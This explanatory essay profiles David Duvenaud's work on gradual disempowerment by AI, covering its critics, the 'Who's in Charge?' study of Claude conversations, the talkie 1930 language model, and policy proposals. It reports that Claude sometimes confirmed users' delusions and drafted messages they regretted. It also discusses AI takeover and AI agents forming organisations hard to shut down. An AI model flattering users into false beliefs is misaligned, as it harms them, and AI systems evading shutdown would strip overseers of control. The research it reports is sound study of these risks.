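It also matters whether keeping people in charge sets a group back once or continually slows its growth. Suppose two rival groups start with equal resources and would otherwise grow at the same rate, but one takes care to keep people in charge (again, the numbers are invented). If this uses up a tenth of its resources once, it keeps about 47% of the total indefinitely. If it instead slows the group's growth from 10% a year to 8%, its share falls to 29% after 50 years and 2.5% after 200. Greenblatt thought a one-off setback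 was more likely. The paper's argument about competition is much stronger if the setback is continual.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that good AI advice was the biggest reason for hope, but he also worried that governments might not let people have assistants that are fully on their side. A government has obvious reasons to forbid an assistant from helping to build a bomb, but it might also forbid one from organising an effective protest. It could keep the fully obedient version for itself.

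The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if developers solve alignment, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long. Duvenaud expects a mixture, in which gradual changes might weaken people's hold on the state until a coup or an AI takeover ends it. On LessWrong, he conceded that *Gradual Disempowerment* perhaps should have included power grabs by people.

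### Protest and politics

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes many forces that push people out and few that counteract them. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences centres his criticism on this imbalance in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He points out that people react to what they expect AI to do, often before it does it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers made limits on AI one of their demands in their 2023 strike. Jedlička also expects different outcomes in the United States, China and the European Union because their laws and institutions differ, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* treats the problem as global.

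This makes a smooth slide less likely, but resistance may still fail. The textile workers failed to stop the looms, and Jedlička accepts that events could unfold as the paper describes for a long time before unrest interrupts them. Duvenaud also expects plenty of protest. He gave the example of the truckers who blocked Canada's capital during the pandemic, a tactic that drivers will lose if trucks drive themselves. The disagreement is about timing, which matters because people have far more leverage if they act while the economy still needs their work.

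### Whether replacement would be bad

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is a loss. He writes that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better on every count. If so, refusing to hand over control might be the worse mistake.

Duvenaud agrees with part of this. He told 80,000 Hours that people will probably hand over most decisions in a good future, provided they would approve of the results if asked. He objects to letting competition determine what comes next, because it favours whatever grows fastest. Memory and communication will survive because they are useful, but children's laughter and family farms may not.

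A more radical critic might welcome AI successors even if they replaced people, just as people today are glad their ancestors could not fix their own morals forever. Duvenaud calls this kind of moral progress an optical illusion. The past looks worse the further back one goes because people judge it by today's values, and a future with different values would look wrong by the same standard. He does not believe that moral facts exist independently of what people think, but he argues that his conclusion holds even if they do, because successors shaped by competition would have no particular reason to care about them.

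Duvenaud put the chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%. If he counted a flourishing world of competing AI beings as a good outcome, the figure would drop to 5% or 10%. Most of his pessimism is therefore about whether what replaces human society would be worth having. He also said he had only weak intuitions about whether competition would win in the long run.

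### What could be tested

Ordinary research can test some of the paper's claims. Economists can follow labour's share of income as AI spreads, and political scientists can check whether governments that rely less on taxing wages spend less on schools or restrict protest more. Oil states already provide data, although their governments differ from others in many other ways. Researchers could also have groups negotiate with and without AI advisers, which would bear on the disagreement with Greenblatt.

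Examples such as the tobacco industry support the claim that failures spread between systems, but there is no estimate of how strong the effect is. The claim that people would lose their property income rests on reasoning and a loose historical comparison. No one can test in advance whether the loss would be permanent.

Even the measurable parts are ambiguous. A manager who follows AI advice may be gaining power or giving it up. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that official measures could also become targets. If the law guaranteed people a share of GDP, he said, some human-AI hybrids might campaign to count as people. Good results may also be misleading, as when a turkey takes each day's feeding as more evidence that the farmer is on its side. Some of the paper's authors are trying to turn its claims into specific forecasting questions, and Duvenaud has since helped look for signs of disempowerment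 in real conversations with AI.

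## What has he worked on since, and what does he propose?

In January 2026 Duvenaud and three colleagues published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether people give up their own judgement when they use an AI assistant. The study covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who had also led the 2023 study of sycophancy, designed and ran the analysis. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas supervised the project and helped with the framing and writing. Sharma and Miles McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product, but an outsider would have had trouble getting the data.

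Under the study's definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she would normally do the opposite. Or it might draft a public comment for her that does not express what she thinks.

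A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could easily have one of these effects. They rated each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe:

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted beliefs | Claude supports a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot |
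| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user hands over moral judgement altogether |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves some significant decisions to Claude | The user leaves many decisions, in many parts of life, to Claude |

AI models did the rating, which protected users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, over 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. That test is lenient, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

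### What the conversations showed

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. If Opus wrongly gave the severe rating to 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

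Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health, but under 1% of those on software, the most popular subject.

Claude distorted users' beliefs mostly by agreeing with them and seldom by inventing facts. In some of the worst conversations, it agreed that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against the user, who then came back with more elaborate claims. Other users had Claude write messages to a partner and apparently sent them word for word.

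The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, often saying they regretted a message Claude had drafted. These figures exclude people who never told Claude about their regrets.

To look for a trend, the team examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, just after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shift towards personal subjects does not fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those subjects. People may have complained less about basic errors as Claude improved,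 which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The trend is therefore weak evidence about Claude's users in general.

Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings stayed above average even when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but were well below average when they had acted against their values. People can regret a message they sent, but they don't usually know a belief is false while they hold it. A company that trained its assistant to maximise such ratings could make this problem worse.

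Anthropic's own preference model did not have that effect in a separate test. The team wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement, and had the preference model choose among up to 32 responses to each. The chosen responses were about as disempowering as the average one. Training an assistant to score well with this model would neither fix the problem nor make it much worse.

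None of this is yet evidence about whole economies or states. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about institutions that stop needing people, even people whose judgement is sound. A worker may lose her job to AI and understand exactly what is happening, and someone who lets Claude write all his messages may still have a salary and a vote. Sharma and colleagues accept that the 2025 scenario could occur with or without the problem they measured. They suggest one way the two could be linked, which is that people who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone. If the joint output doesn't reflect the human partner's values, a growing part of the economy won't reflect human values either. Testing this would require data on what such teams produce, but the study covers only single conversations.

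### A language model from 1930

Duvenaud built talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters, with Nick Levine and Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT. One purpose of the model is to test whether a forecasting method would have worked in the past, since nobody can yet check a forecast of the economy of 2040. The three set its cut-off at 31 December 1930 because American copyright had expired on works up to that date (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Anyone can download the model and build on it under an open licence (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

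Duvenaud explained the plan to 80,000 Hours while the project was still at an early stage:

1. Train a model only on text from before a certain date, such as 1931.
2. Measure how likely it finds real headlines from 1940.
3. Adjust the prompts and supporting software until the forecasts improve.
4. Use the same prompts and software with a model trained on text up to 2025, and ask it about 2035.

Having a model spread its probability over every possible headline avoids a problem with yes-or-no questions, which can hint at the answer. Duvenaud said that if a visitor from the future asked him whether Lithuania was about to invade Canada, the question alone would make him start to worry.

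The score is the model's surprise at a text:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length in bytes

A byte is roughly one character. If a model gives a headline of 100 characters a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰, it scores 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2 bits per byte. A model that gave the same headline a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ would score 1.0, which is a better forecast.

In an early trial, Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. As expected, later history is harder for the model, but the trial does not yet show that it can forecast anything. The rise in surprise may come from the vocabulary. Duvenaud gave the example of a president's new nickname, which could change the score substantially even if a model had predicted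 the event.

The team collected 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases, all of which had to be transcribed from paper. A model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, although simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would ruin the experiment.

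Later facts still got into the training data through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. The researchers wrote a program to find and remove such texts, but it missed some. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and even some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Its forecasts for the 1930s and 1940s are therefore suspect, and the leaks may partly explain why surprise rises most in the 1950s.

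Talkie also has a conversational version. The team trained it first on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, and then with Claude models as judge and conversation partner. This second stage gave it some modern habits. Anthropic and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supported the project with money and computing power.

Duvenaud most wants forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. He expects a shortage of these, whereas companies already have good reasons to forecast prices. These policy forecasts are also the hardest to check, because history shows only the results of policies that governments chose. A model of the 1930s can be scored on what followed a tariff, but not on what would have happened without it.

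### Three workshops

Duvenaud has also tried to interest economists, historians and political scientists in these questions. On 14 July 2025, he held a workshop alongside ICML with Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). The workshop's topic was whether any stable and good arrangement of society could exist after AGI.

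Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts", his name for groups that use every resource to spread as fast as possible. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that such a race would waste resources, because a civilisation can get more computing from the same energy by using it slowly.

Two other speakers disagreed about how competition between states affects their citizens' welfare. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, argued from history that it sometimes forces states to treat their citizens badly. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a mathematical model in which two rival states can settle into a stable pattern that preserves welfare. The result is only modestly reassuring, since it depends on there being just two states. Duvenaud was mainly pleased that MacInnes had taken a position clear enough for Patell to rebut.

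Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, made the most concrete proposal. He suggested filling the internet with examples of AI systems doing useful work in a morally good way, so that future models would learn from them. Duvenaud liked the idea but did not think it would fully solve any problem.

In his *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025), he concluded that nobody had yet described an especially plausible future in which human interests are respected, and that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he worried that the workshop would give the impression that experts had the problem under control.

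A workshop in San Diego on 3 December gave more attention to economics. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* included the economist Anton Korinek and Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which studies how to share the wealth from AI. Yelizarova made clear how expensive a global basic income would be. Korinek suggested talking about relative prices instead of falling costs, which is relevant to Duvenaud's fear that people could be priced out of land and energy.

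The next workshop took place in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, listed talks by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "typical, reasonably-good future" and by David Krueger on how to pause AGI. In it, the organisers still asked, ten months after the first workshop, whether any stable outcome would preserve human values that do not help in competition.

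### What he thinks should happen

In May 2025, Duvenaud proposed four steps in a Guardian article, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute summarised in *Are humans becoming obsolete?* The steps closely follow the four aims in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In September he co-wrote an article for The Economist on whether democracy can survive the end of human employment. He went into more detail in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in summer 2025.

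Better forecasts are meant to make costly decisions easier. A politician who wants an expensive international agreement has a stronger case if AI forecasters that all sides trust predict disaster without it. But forecasts may not be enough. Duvenaud pointed out that the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all thought advanced AI might be catastrophic, yet built rival companies. He also expects people to draw opposite lessons from an AI disaster, as they did from the pandemic, when some blamed weak public health measures and others blamed excessive ones.

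He wants to improve institutions while governments still depend on people. Researchers could test new designs on simulated villages or small economies in which language models play the inhabitants, although he admits that these are ridiculously oversimplified. He also thinks countries should treat the written principles that guide AI systems as seriously as their constitutions. Otherwise, he expects politicians to reward their supporters by adding a line that tells the AI to put those supporters first.

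This makes him more favourable to open models, which people can run and instruct for themselves. Open models could also help someone make a biological weapon, which worries him a great deal. But he expects governments to use that danger to justify excessive control. He said he would be "over the moon" if someone found a technical way to prevent terrorism while leaving people otherwise free to use AI as they liked.

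Duvenaud also supports better tools for coordination, such as ways for rival countries to inspect an AI system and confirm that it will enforce an agreement. These tools could be dangerous because AI systems may be able to use them more easily than people can. He expects people to keep giving AI systems bitcoin wallets and telling them to make money. If many such systems could make reliable deals with one another, they might form organisations that would be hard to shut down. He was unsure whether faster progress on coordination would help people or machines more, but he would probably support it.

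He would also support delaying much more powerful AI if everyone could agree to it. He considers this unlikely and thinks that in practice governments would take over the private projects. He fears that outcome but judged it "barely" better than the alternative. The main tension in his proposals is that an agreement strong enough to restrain competition needs a powerful enforcer, but he does not trust governments with that much power over AI.

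### Advisory work

In 2025 Duvenaud served on the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which advises the federal government. His CV, last updated in June 2026, also lists him as a scientific adviser to three organisations: Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception; LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit for designing safer AI; and AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies. He has co-directed the AI Safety Foundation, a charity, since 2024.

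From June 2025 to March 2026 he advised Workshop Labs, a start-up that tried to put some of his ideas into practice. It planned to train a personal AI on each worker's knowledge. The worker would own the AI and collect the income from it. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this might keep income spread more widely for a while, but could also speed up the replacement of people. Thinking Machines, a larger AI company, has since bought Workshop Labs.
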